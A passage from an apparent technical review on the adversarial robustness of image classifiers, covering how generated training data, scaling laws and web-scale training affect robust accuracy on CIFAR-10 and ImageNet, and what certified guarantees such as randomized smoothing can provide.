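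About half of the 19-point difference between the two extremes in the last column comes from preventing overfitting, which early stopping can also do. The other ten points are a gain over the best network early stopping could produce.

Most of the benefit came from the first 500,000 generated images. The last row is weak evidence of what 50 million images can do, because the network sees only 14 million generated images in 400 epochs and so never saw most of the collection. The step from 1 million to 10 million is more informative. The network saw each image once or twice instead of about 14 times, and the gain was less than a point. A network of this size, trained for this long, apparently no longer lacked data.

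The cause of robust overfitting is still disputed, but another observation points to scarce data. Adversarial training routinely uses random flips and crops of the training images, but stronger alterations that help ordinary training, such as blanking out patches, recolouring or blending images, had mostly failed to improve adversarial training further. Gowal and colleagues suggest that these variants are too similar to the originals and that the network needs images different from those it already has.

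### Model size and training time

The networks in the record table also differ in size and in how long they trained. These factors matter much more when there is plenty of data. With 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3% by training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best result from 54.6% to 53.1%. In a separate comparison with 1 million generated images, a network with seven times as many weights scored about two points higher than the smaller one.

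Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) saw the same pattern across 320 CIFAR-10 networks in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. When they trained on the original images only, results depended strongly on the loss function and on whether they averaged the weights during training. With a million generated images, those choices mattered less and network size mattered more. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports a similar result for networks with robustness certificates. Enlarging such a network raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy, and generated images helped to fix this.

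Some of the most recent progress came without extra data. Wu and colleagues used the same 50 million generated images throughout. A transformer with 85 million weights reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs, and one with 302 million weights reached 74.97% after 10,000. The larger network passed Bartoldson and colleagues' result with a sixth as many distinct generated images. Because the architecture also changed, it is hard to say how much more images would have helped.

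Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier work had often split its computing budget poorly between network size and training data. Using the same amount of computing as Wang and colleagues' best run, they trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a point higher. At that budget, more data helped more than a bigger network.

### Why generated images help

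A generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set adds no new observations of frogs or trucks. The generator and the classifier together form one procedure that turns 50,000 labelled images into a robust classifier. Any limit on what a learner can infer from 50,000 images, such as the one Schmidt and colleagues proved for Gaussian data, applies to the whole procedure. Since the procedure now reaches almost 75%, the original images, together with whatever knowledge about pictures researchers built into the network designs, must have held enough information for that result. The networks that stopped at 57% left some of that information unused.

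Gowal and colleagues explain how this can happen. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labels about 95% of new images correctly, so its labels for generated images are mostly right. Adversarial training then trains the new network to keep each of those labels under every perturbation the training procedure can find. The generated images thus add points at which the network is trained to be robust, in regions where the original training set was already enough to determine the right label but adversarial training had not been applied.

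They also give conditions under which this works perfectly, for a network of unlimited size trained with unlimited computation:

- The ordinary classifier is right on every realistic image.
- The generator never produces a picture that is an adversarial example for the ordinary classifier.
- The generator has some chance of producing any realistic image.

The last condition is coverage, which means that the generator must produce every kind of picture that occurs in reality, though the pictures need not look good on average. Coverage takes computing time instead of photographs. If the network is limited in size, the generator must also produce each kind of picture about as often as it really occurs, because the network has too few weights to use any on pictures that never occur.

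To test how poor added images can be and still improve robustness, Gowal and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the 5,000 training images of each class and drew 100,000 samples from each. The samples were extremely blurry, but training on a mixture of 80% original images and 20% blurry ones raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Every mixture with at least half original images improved robustness, which fell when the share of originals was smaller, as expected for a network of limited size.

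Better generators help much more. Wang and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, as computed by a standard network, and is zero when they match. They generated a million images at each of several quality levels by changing the number of denoising steps. Robust accuracy was 54.4% without generated images, 57.8% with images at an FID of 35.5, 62.8% at 2.5, and 63.4% at 1.8.

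Generated images can even replace the real ones. Wu and colleagues' transformer was 56.9% accurate under PGD when trained on real images alone, 73.6% when trained on generated images alone, and 73.8% with the best mixture, which was 90% generated. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier on 300 million generated images, each shown once, and no real ones. It reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than any earlier network.

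A real photograph may still improve robustness more than a generated one. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained the same network design with each kind of data. According to RobustBench, it reached 66.56% robust accuracy with extra photographs and 64.20% with a million generated pictures. Those pictures came from an early generator, and networks trained with pictures from later generators have scored above 66.56%.

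These results fit the coverage explanation only if coverage means having training pictures, real or generated, at enough places among the valid images. They contradict the stronger claim that robustness requires more photographs. Gowal and colleagues offer some direct support for the weaker version. They compared four types of generator and found that the diffusion model's pictures came closest to the test images in a network's feature space. They used that model to get their 66.10% result.

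But 50 million images are few compared with the covering count. For an intrinsic dimension between 13 and 26, multiplying the number of images by 1,000 brings the nearest one only 23% to 41% closer, even if every generated image is as useful as a new photograph. That change seems too small to explain a rise from 54% to over 70%, unless robustness carries over from one image to others that share its features.

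Generated pictures may also help for reasons unrelated to coverage, such as keeping the network from memorizing the training set. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that image quality is the main factor and point to earlier evidence that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones. They also found that a classifier trained with generated pictures could keep 99% of its clean accuracy using 11 directions in its feature space, compared with 14 for one trained without them. This suggests another reason, that pictures typical of their class could teach a network simpler and sturdier features without filling any blind spots. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on the training images fell as the generated set grew, and concluded the opposite, that the set includes pictures that are hard to classify robustly.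 That drop is weak evidence, since a network of fixed size would fit a larger set less closely even if the pictures were easy.

Huang and colleagues also showed that a diffusion model can help without supplying any training images. During adversarial training, they made the classifier's internal features more similar to those the diffusion model computes while removing noise.

| Generated training images | Network | Usual method | With the generator's features |
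|---|---|---|---|
| None | Convolutional, 34 layers | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| 1 million | Convolutional, 28 layers | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| 20 million | Convolutional, 28 layers | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| 50 million | Transformer | 71.3% | 72.0% |

The gain is largest without generated pictures, which suggests that the features and the pictures contain some of the same information. When Huang and colleagues instead took the features from a classifier trained on noisy images, the result with a million pictures was 62.6%, worse than using no outside features. Learning to generate pictures therefore seems to extract information from the 50,000 images that learning to classify them does not. This points to a fault in how classifiers learn, which is the rival explanation, although in practice extra pictures correct most of it.

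A more specific test would check which test images benefit. If generated images work by filling gaps in the original training set, the improvement should be largest on test images that are far from that set and close to a generated image. Overall averages cannot show whether it is.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out more than 200 training runs to predict how far this approach can go. They varied the size of the network from 6 to 316 million weights, the number of generated pictures from 5 to 100 million, and the quality of the generator. In nearly all cases the network saw each picture only once. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

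$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. The third is a floor that neither a larger network nor more data can lower, and it rises as the generator gets worse. The exponents are small, so halving the second term takes about 20 times as many pictures.

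The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the remaining failure comes from too little data. The table starts from the record network and removes one limit at a time. That network has 366 million weights and was shown 500 million pictures with an FID of 1.65 (300 million distinct pictures, some shown twice). The accuracies are calculated from the loss using Bartoldson and colleagues' own conversion.

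| Limits removed | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 74% |
| Number of pictures | 0.62 | 79% |
| Number of pictures and network size | 0.56 | 84% |
| Number of pictures, network size and generator quality | 0.48 | 90% |

The prediction in the first row is close to the measured 73.71%. Unlimited images from the same generator would recover about 5 or 6 of the 26 points between that and 100%, a larger network about 4, and a perfect generator about 6. The last 10 points would remain. A scarcity of real photographs may account for some of the generator's 6 points, because a generator trained on more photographs would probably match reality better.

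These shares depend on extrapolating far beyond the data. A second formula, which fits low-quality generators better, has a floor of 0.52, which implies a ceiling of about 87%. The step to a perfect generator is especially uncertain because the formula equates an FID of zero with an unlimited supply of new CIFAR-10 pictures. FID compares generated pictures with the original training images, so a generator that copied those images would also score close to zero but add nothing.

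Approaching the ceiling would take an impractical amount of computation. The record network took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. The formula predicts a robust accuracy of about 80% with about 7,000 times as many operations and a generator of the same quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips in use in 2024, even with perfect data. Adversarial training accounts for part of this, because each update with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as an update in ordinary training.

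Debenedetti and colleagues had found even steeper diminishing returns a few months earlier. They fitted the best robust accuracy at each level of computation to a simple power law:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\propto\; (\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

Under this law, ten times as much computation raises robust accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. But their networks trained on at most a million generated images, so the law mostly describes the effect of adding computation without adding data. They note that the networks trained with generated data improved faster. In Wang and colleagues' runs with 20 million images, six times as much training raised accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.03, which is three times the law's exponent but still small.

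Debenedetti and colleagues also failed to reproduce one of the results they built on. Using what they believed was the same recipe as Gowal and colleagues, they measured 59.9% instead of the published 63.6%. Since two attempts at the same experiment differed by almost four points, small improvements in the record may not mean much.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacks within the budget change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified before or after the attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals.

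People classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the ceiling in the formula. The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this calculation.

A stricter count lowers the 10% figure to 7.3% of the test set, or 727 images. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The 10% figure also includes images that were hard before the attack, since people misclassified more than one in ten of the originals in this group. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, still well below the estimate for people, which rises to 96.5%.

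The study was small, and its participants knew the dataset well. The comparison was also unequal because the attacker designed each perturbation to fool the network. Perturbations designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. The 90% ceiling may agree with the 90.5% for people partly by luck, since the choice of formula moves the ceiling by three points.

The invalid images also cast doubt on whether a perfectly robust classifier exists. In 39% of them, or about 280 images, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. For example, an attacked horse looked like a dog. If that picture is a valid dog, then a valid horse and a valid dog lie within 8/255 of each other, and no classifier can be robust at both. Yang and colleagues measured a much larger separation, but only between photographs in the dataset. These images suggest that the classes themselves are much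 closer together in places.

Such images appear mainly when the attacked network is already robust. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with changes that mean nothing to a person, while a robust network often fails only when the picture starts to resemble another class. The problem therefore grows as networks improve, in training as well as testing. Bartoldson and colleagues show an attack of the kind used in training that turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which adversarial training would still have labelled "horse". More data would not remove this conflict between image and label, but a smaller perturbation budget or an attack that has to preserve the true class would.

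## Does more training data close the gap on ImageNet?

Zhang and colleagues concluded in their blind-spot study that current adversarial training "cannot scale to datasets with a large (intrinsic) dimension", such as ImageNet. ImageNet has since become a good test of this prediction. Researchers have found better ways to train on its original 1.28 million photographs and have also trained on a thousand times as many images.

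### Early attempts

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained ImageNet networks on attacked images and found that the networks became robust to one-step attacks. Some of this robustness was illusory, because the attack uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation's pattern. As a result, the networks could classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones, an effect the paper calls label leaking.

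Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, described earlier attempts to scale the method to ImageNet as unsuccessful. They chose an easier goal, resisting attackers who cannot see inside the network. Training on perturbations computed for other networks made their ImageNet networks more robust to perturbations transferred from networks not used in training.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported the first ImageNet network trained with PGD, the multi-step attack that had worked for training on CIFAR-10. The extra attack steps took so much computation that the project split the work among 50 workers.

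These early results are weak evidence that a lack of data was the problem. Mądry and colleagues had found that one-step training could leave networks with no resistance to PGD even on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet network trained the same way would probably have failed no matter how many images it was trained on.

### Better training on the same photographs

The table shows how robust accuracy rose in the RobustBench ranking by Croce and colleagues, as of May 2026. The ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, half the budget used for CIFAR-10, and the images have far more pixels, so the figures for the two datasets are not directly comparable.

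| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| 2020 | Wide ResNet-50-2 | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L with a new first stage | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| 2023 | Swin-L with MIMIR | 78.6% | 59.7% |

Robust accuracy on ImageNet doubled in four years with almost no new images. According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet networks on RobustBench used no extra training data. The networks also grew, but size explains only part of the gain. Among networks with fewer than 30 million weights, a ResNet-50 from 2020 reached 35.0% robust accuracy, and a ConvNeXt-T from 2023 reached 49.5%.

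Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), trained that ConvNeXt-T and the larger ConvNeXt-L in the table. They started from pretrained networks instead of random weights, trained for longer, and heavily altered the training images. Earlier work had advised against heavy alterations, and they had mostly failed on CIFAR-10.

Designs of this kind usually shrink the image sharply in their first layer. Singh and colleagues also replaced that layer with a ConvStem, which spreads the shrinking over several layers. They trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but the largest gains were against ℓ2 attacks.

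| Network | ℓ∞ robust accuracy, usual first layer | With ConvStem | ℓ2 robust accuracy, usual first layer | With ConvStem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 49.5% | 38.0% | 48.4% |
| ViT-S | 44.0% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 50.4% |

Both versions of each network learned from the same photographs, so they must have contained information about robustness that the usual design did not use. This supports the view that networks could learn robust classifiers but fail to do so.

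They also found that, without retraining, their networks became more robust when given larger test images, up to a point, even though the attacker could then change more values. This complicates the idea that more pixels make a network more fragile. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the ConvNeXt-L at 57.7% with 224-pixel images and 59.4% with 320-pixel images. The finer detail in the larger images apparently helped the network more than it helped the attacker.

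Chang Liu and colleagues trained the Swin-L network for 300 passes over the ImageNet training set against a three-step attack. MIMIR, a method based on learning to fill in hidden parts of pictures, leads it by 0.12 percentage points, or six of the 5,000 images RobustBench uses to test ImageNet networks.

### Training on a billion images

Wang, Li and colleagues trained networks on up to 1.3 billion images with a method they call AdvXL. They estimate that ordinary adversarial training at this scale would have taken about 20 times as much computation, so they split the training into two stages.

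Most of the training happens in the first stage, which uses small images, 112 or 84 pixels across, and an attack of only one or two steps. The networks are vision transformers, so halving an image's width leaves a quarter as many patches to process. In the second stage, the networks train briefly on ImageNet photographs at 224 pixels, with a three-step attack.

They measured how these shortcuts affected the robust accuracy of a small transformer trained only on ImageNet. With full-size images in both stages, its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 54.5%. Using 112-pixel images in the first stage cut that stage's computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy to 52.5%. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was 39.3%. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage did not change the final result.

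The two largest image collections come from the web and have captions instead of class labels. To train on them, Wang, Li and colleagues used the text half of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to turn each caption into a list of numbers. They kept this text network fixed and trained the image network to produce a similar list for the matching image, even when an attacker has perturbed it. The same text network can turn the names of the ImageNet classes into a classifier.

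Their largest network has about a billion weights. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above Liu and colleagues' Swin-L, and took about 12 times as much computation to train.

Some of this gain comes from better recognition in general, because clean accuracy also rose, from 78.9% to 83.9%. Attacks succeeded on 24% of the images that the Swin-L classified correctly and on 15% of those that the new network classified correctly. If the attack success rate had not changed, the higher clean accuracy would have added about 4 points of robust accuracy. The other 7 or 8 points come from greater resistance to attack.

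### Separating data, network size and training time

The record network had more weights than its predecessors and was trained for longer on more images. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a series of smaller networks that partly separates the effects of these factors. The four training sets were ImageNet-1K, the larger ImageNet-21K with 13 million labelled photographs, and two web collections, LAION-400M and DataComp-1B. They measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, so these figures are comparable with each other but not with AutoAttack results.

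| Network | Images in the largest training set | Images shown in the first stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.28 million | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | 1.28 million | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | 1.28 million | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
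| ViT-H | 13 million | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

In the only comparison that changes the data alone, training ViT-L on ten times as many different photographs, for the same amount of training, raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points. Tripling the training time on the larger set then added another 2.2 points. On ImageNet-1K, longer training had given diminishing returns.

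Using a larger network also helped more when there was more data. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H added 0.2 points with 1.28 million photographs and 2.2 points with 13 million, although the second comparison is less exact because ViT-H trained on smaller images and against a stronger attack in the first stage. As on CIFAR-10, much of the benefit of extra images therefore seems to come from allowing larger networks and longer training to keep improving robustness on unseen images.

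The web collections cannot be analysed in this way because data and training time grew together. For ViT-H, 100 times as many images and 6.5 times as much training together added 7.7 points, and no network in the series trained for as long on fewer images. Network size alone probably contributed little to the final record, since a ViT-H trained on the same billion images reached 69.8% under AutoAttack, only 1.2 points below the billion-weight network.

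Data also changed which network design worked best. On ImageNet-1K, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B scored 54.2% and the transformer ViT-B scored 52.5%. With LAION-400M, the larger ConvNeXt-L scored 58.5% and ViT-L scored 62.2%. The built-in knowledge of images in convolutional networks seems most useful when images are scarce, since transformers have to learn more of it from examples.

### The current record

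AdvXL's 71.0% appears to be the highest published AutoAttack result for ImageNet at this budget. RobustBench does not list it, so the MIMIR network ranks first there with 59.68%. Bunzel's list from July 2026 gives 62.12% for a Swin-L with the MeanSparse modification. RobustBench reports the lowest robust accuracy known for each network, which is 58.92% for this one, slightly below its figure for the unmodified Swin-L.

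Even the AutoAttack figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that succeeded on more images than AutoAttack did for every robust ImageNet model tested.

Robust networks are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet network on RobustBench with an ordinary network of the same design and found that the robust ones scored 8.5 points lower on average. The best ordinary network of any design that Bunzel lists reached 91.0%, about 7 points above AdvXL's 83.9%.

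### Ordinary networks trained on more data

Very large datasets might also make networks more robust without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 such networks, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures in six ways, including random colour changes, semi-transparent geometric patterns, blur and similar damage, and artistic renderings of the objects. On average, the attack success rate was 3.16 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training images.

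These alterations are often easy to see, and none of them uses the network's gradients to find its weakest point, so the result concerns a different kind of robustness than AutoAttack measures. On RobustBench, an ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.5% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest testing gradient-based attacks next to see whether the trend holds.

The 3.16 points also overstate the effect of data, because networks trained on more images tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted dataset size and network size together, ten times as many images lowered attack success by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many weights lowered it by 12.5. The networks also differ in design, training method and data quality, so this fit does not isolate the effect of adding images either. But among CLIP networks of the same design, those trained on larger datasets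 were almost always more robust.

The choice of images seems to matter too. The most robust network, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and attacks against it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Networks of similar size trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust.

In a smaller experiment, Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks further on pictures covered with geometric patterns. The networks learned to cope with patterns of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours. Their robustness generalised well to some kinds of change and hardly at all to others, much as in the contrast test on MNIST.

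### Whether robust networks categorize pictures as people do

A network that had learned the same categories as people should also agree with them on unfamiliar pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, including Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

They took the networks two at a time and searched for image generator inputs that produced pictures the two confidently labeled differently. One network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

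On images designed to make two networks disagree, each network matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice close to 50% of the time.

The average is about 50% by design, because the two networks always disagree and every human answer matches exactly one of them. One network could still have scored much higher than the rest. In simulations, a network that shared people's category boundaries scored 86% to 88%, but none of the four came near that.

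The results for 17 other robust networks are easier to interpret because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to create the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people detectably more often.

Adversarial training applies close to the training images, but these pictures could lie far from all of them. A network can therefore become more robust by the usual measure while its categories elsewhere remain unlike people's. All 17 networks came from RobustBench, so the study does not show whether training on a billion images, as in AdvXL, brings a network's categories closer to people's.

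### Coverage or better features

The covering formula implies that the extra images in AdvXL did not work by filling gaps between training images, because they would have brought the nearest training image only slightly closer to a typical test image. For an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43, the range Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet, a thousand times as many images brings the nearest one only 15% to 23% closer. That calculation generously treats every web image as equivalent to a new ImageNet photograph, although many web images show none of the thousand ImageNet classes.

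More plausibly, varied images taught the networks features whose robustness carries over to new pictures. AdvXL networks were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but the largest one reached 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of length 2, about 14 points above the previous best for networks trained that way. Some of this transfer is to be expected, because an ℓ2 perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by only about 1.3 brightness levels. But an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels and far exceed the ℓ∞ limit there.

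The features are also useful for other tasks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports using two AdvXL networks to process images in a system built around a language model. The systems with AdvXL networks scored higher on every test, with and without attacks, than one with a smaller adversarially trained transformer. The difference in size may explain some of the advantage.

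In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP network adversarially from the start on web-scale data, whereas earlier projects had only fine-tuned an already trained CLIP network. The new network's robustness on ImageNet was about 20% higher than that of the best earlier vision-language models. This again suggests that robustness improves when a network learns its features through adversarial training on a wide range of images.

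Coverage could still account for some of the gains. Web collections may contain pictures very similar to some ImageNet test photographs, and even a few such pictures could help on those photographs. AdvXL's published results are averages over the test set, so they do not show whether the gains were largest on test images far from the original training set.

The prediction that adversarial training could not scale to ImageNet was wrong. Better methods and larger networks added about 30 points to accuracy under attack using only the original photographs, and training on web-scale data added another 11. But Zhang and colleagues' narrower claim, that no practical dataset covers every blind spot, has not been refuted. The record network misclassifies 16% of test images before any attack, and attacks cause it to misclassify another 13%, for a total of 29%.

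In the AdvXL series, robust accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 points for each tenfold increase in images, but training time also increased. If that rate continued, raising robust accuracy from 71% to 80% would take roughly 200 to 1,000 times as many images, or about 260 billion to 1.3 trillion.

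## What can be guaranteed for images not yet seen

A robust accuracy of 71% describes images that researchers have already collected and attacked. A network in use meets new images, and one could make three kinds of promise about them:

- A certificate covers one image. When the image arrives, a program computes a distance within which no perturbation can change the network's answer.
- A statistical guarantee covers an average. It puts a lower limit on the share of new images from the same source that the network classifies correctly and robustly.
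- A universal guarantee covers every valid image, however unusual.

High dimension and scarce data mainly make the universal guarantee harder to obtain. They don't change how many test images a statistical guarantee requires, and their effect on certificates depends on the norm.

### The average over new images

Suppose a network classifies a share p of n test images correctly and with a certificate for the full perturbation budget. If the test images are a random sample, then with 95% confidence the share among all images from the same source differs from p by at most about

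$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a result of 71% on 5,000 images, the number RobustBench uses for ImageNet, this margin is 1.3 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids the approximation in this formula, gives 1.9. The formula contains neither the number of pixels nor the intrinsic dimension, because each image counts only as a success or a failure. A few thousand images are therefore enough to measure how robust a network is, even though training it to be robust may take billions.

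This works only for certified accuracy. If the 71% was measured with attacks, the margin accounts for sampling error but not for perturbations that the attacks missed.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the new images come from another source, or if developers used the test images to choose between networks. Even when it holds, it limits only the average error rate. If one image in a thousand shows a truck lying on its side, a network could fail on all of these and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Ruling out rare failures takes far more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a network fails on fewer than one image in a million, developers would have to test it on about three million images without a single failure.

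### Every valid image

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* contains a theorem on how much data robust learning can require. Its example works like Li and colleagues' grid. An attacker can erase the one tiny value that reveals the label, so a robust classifier must rely on the pattern formed by the other d − 1 values, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. The 2^(d−1) patterns can be labelled in any way, so the training data give no information about the labels of patterns they don't include.

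With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, 23 dimensions are enough to keep every learning algorithm's robust accuracy, averaged over the possible labellings, below 51%.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also proves a bound in the other direction. If some classifier withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation up to δ, a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches 99% robust accuracy at δ/2 with

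$$n \ge 37\,\lceil 1/\delta \rceil^{d}$$

training examples. Yang and colleagues' distances between CIFAR-10 classes suggest a δ of about 0.106, which gives 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. Even that would secure only an average of 99%, not every image.

Photographs are much less arbitrary than this example, but CIFAR-10 shares one of its features. When the researchers removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, only about 2% of the variance remained, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder still reached about 85% test accuracy. When they restored the 16 directions with the most variance, an ordinary network reached 86%, but a network trained for certified robustness reached only 35% robust accuracy. The low-variance directions generalize well but are too weak for a robust classifier to use, and the 16 restored directions generalize poorly.

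If a correctly classified photograph has a certified radius R, the network gives the same label to every valid image within R of it. Extending this guarantee to all valid images would take a labelled photograph within R of each one, so the covering count applies to certificates too. Suppose a typical new image lies eight radii from the nearest labelled photograph and the intrinsic dimension is 20. Closing the gap would take about 8²⁰, or 10¹⁸, times as many photographs.

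Nobody can write down the set of valid images, so a computer has no precise statement to check. Universal guarantees are possible where the structure of the data is known. In Schmidt and colleagues' model with values of +1 and −1, rounding removes every perturbation smaller than 1 from every input, whatever the dimension. The combination of high dimension and unknown structure prevents such a guarantee for photographs.

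### Randomized smoothing

Certificates ask for much less, and randomized smoothing can provide them for networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version now in general use. It turns any classifier, which they call the base classifier, into a smoothed one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
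2. Run the base classifier on each copy and count its answers as votes.
3. Return the class with the most votes.
4. From the count, compute a lower limit p_A on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and an upper limit p_B for any other label.

The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

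where Φ⁻¹, as before, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A, as Cohen and colleagues do in practice, simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "truck". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least 98.9%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.1.

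The proof asks which base classifier would be worst for the defender. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all base classifiers that give "truck" a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Prescott and colleagues used the same property of Gaussian distributions to show how close a classifier's errors must be. Here it limits how quickly errors can take over the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote probabilities alone can never justify a larger radius.

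In an ImageNet-sized image, noise with a σ of 0.5 has a length of about 194, roughly 170 times the certified radius in the example. The base classifier must therefore recognize very noisy images. Developers either train it on noisy images or use a diffusion model to denoise each copy before classifying it.

The votes also take a lot of computation. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The certified radius grows slowly with the number of votes, and is only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 agree.

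### The dimension barrier for ℓ∞ certificates

The smoothing radius does not depend on the number of pixels, but this helps only against ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can have an ℓ2 norm as large as ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, or R/388 for ImageNet. The ℓ2 radius of 1.1 in the example therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about three-quarters of one brightness level, while the usual budget is four levels. Certifying four levels with the same share of votes would take a σ of about 2.7 times the full range from black to white.

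Another kind of noise might seem to offer a way out. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that independent noise of any shape has the same problem. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all d values. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, but raising every value by ε shifts the sum by εd, which overtakes the noise once ε is larger than roughly σ/√d. The exact bound on the ℓ∞ radius is

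$$r_\infty \le \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right)$$

With the numbers from the example, this is about 2.2 brightness levels at ImageNet's size, so even the best independent noise of that strength could not reach the usual budget. Some choices, such as noise spread evenly between −b and b, are much worse. Kumar and colleagues proved that the radius for this noise is below 2b/d, which is less than a hundredth of a brightness level when b covers the full pixel range.

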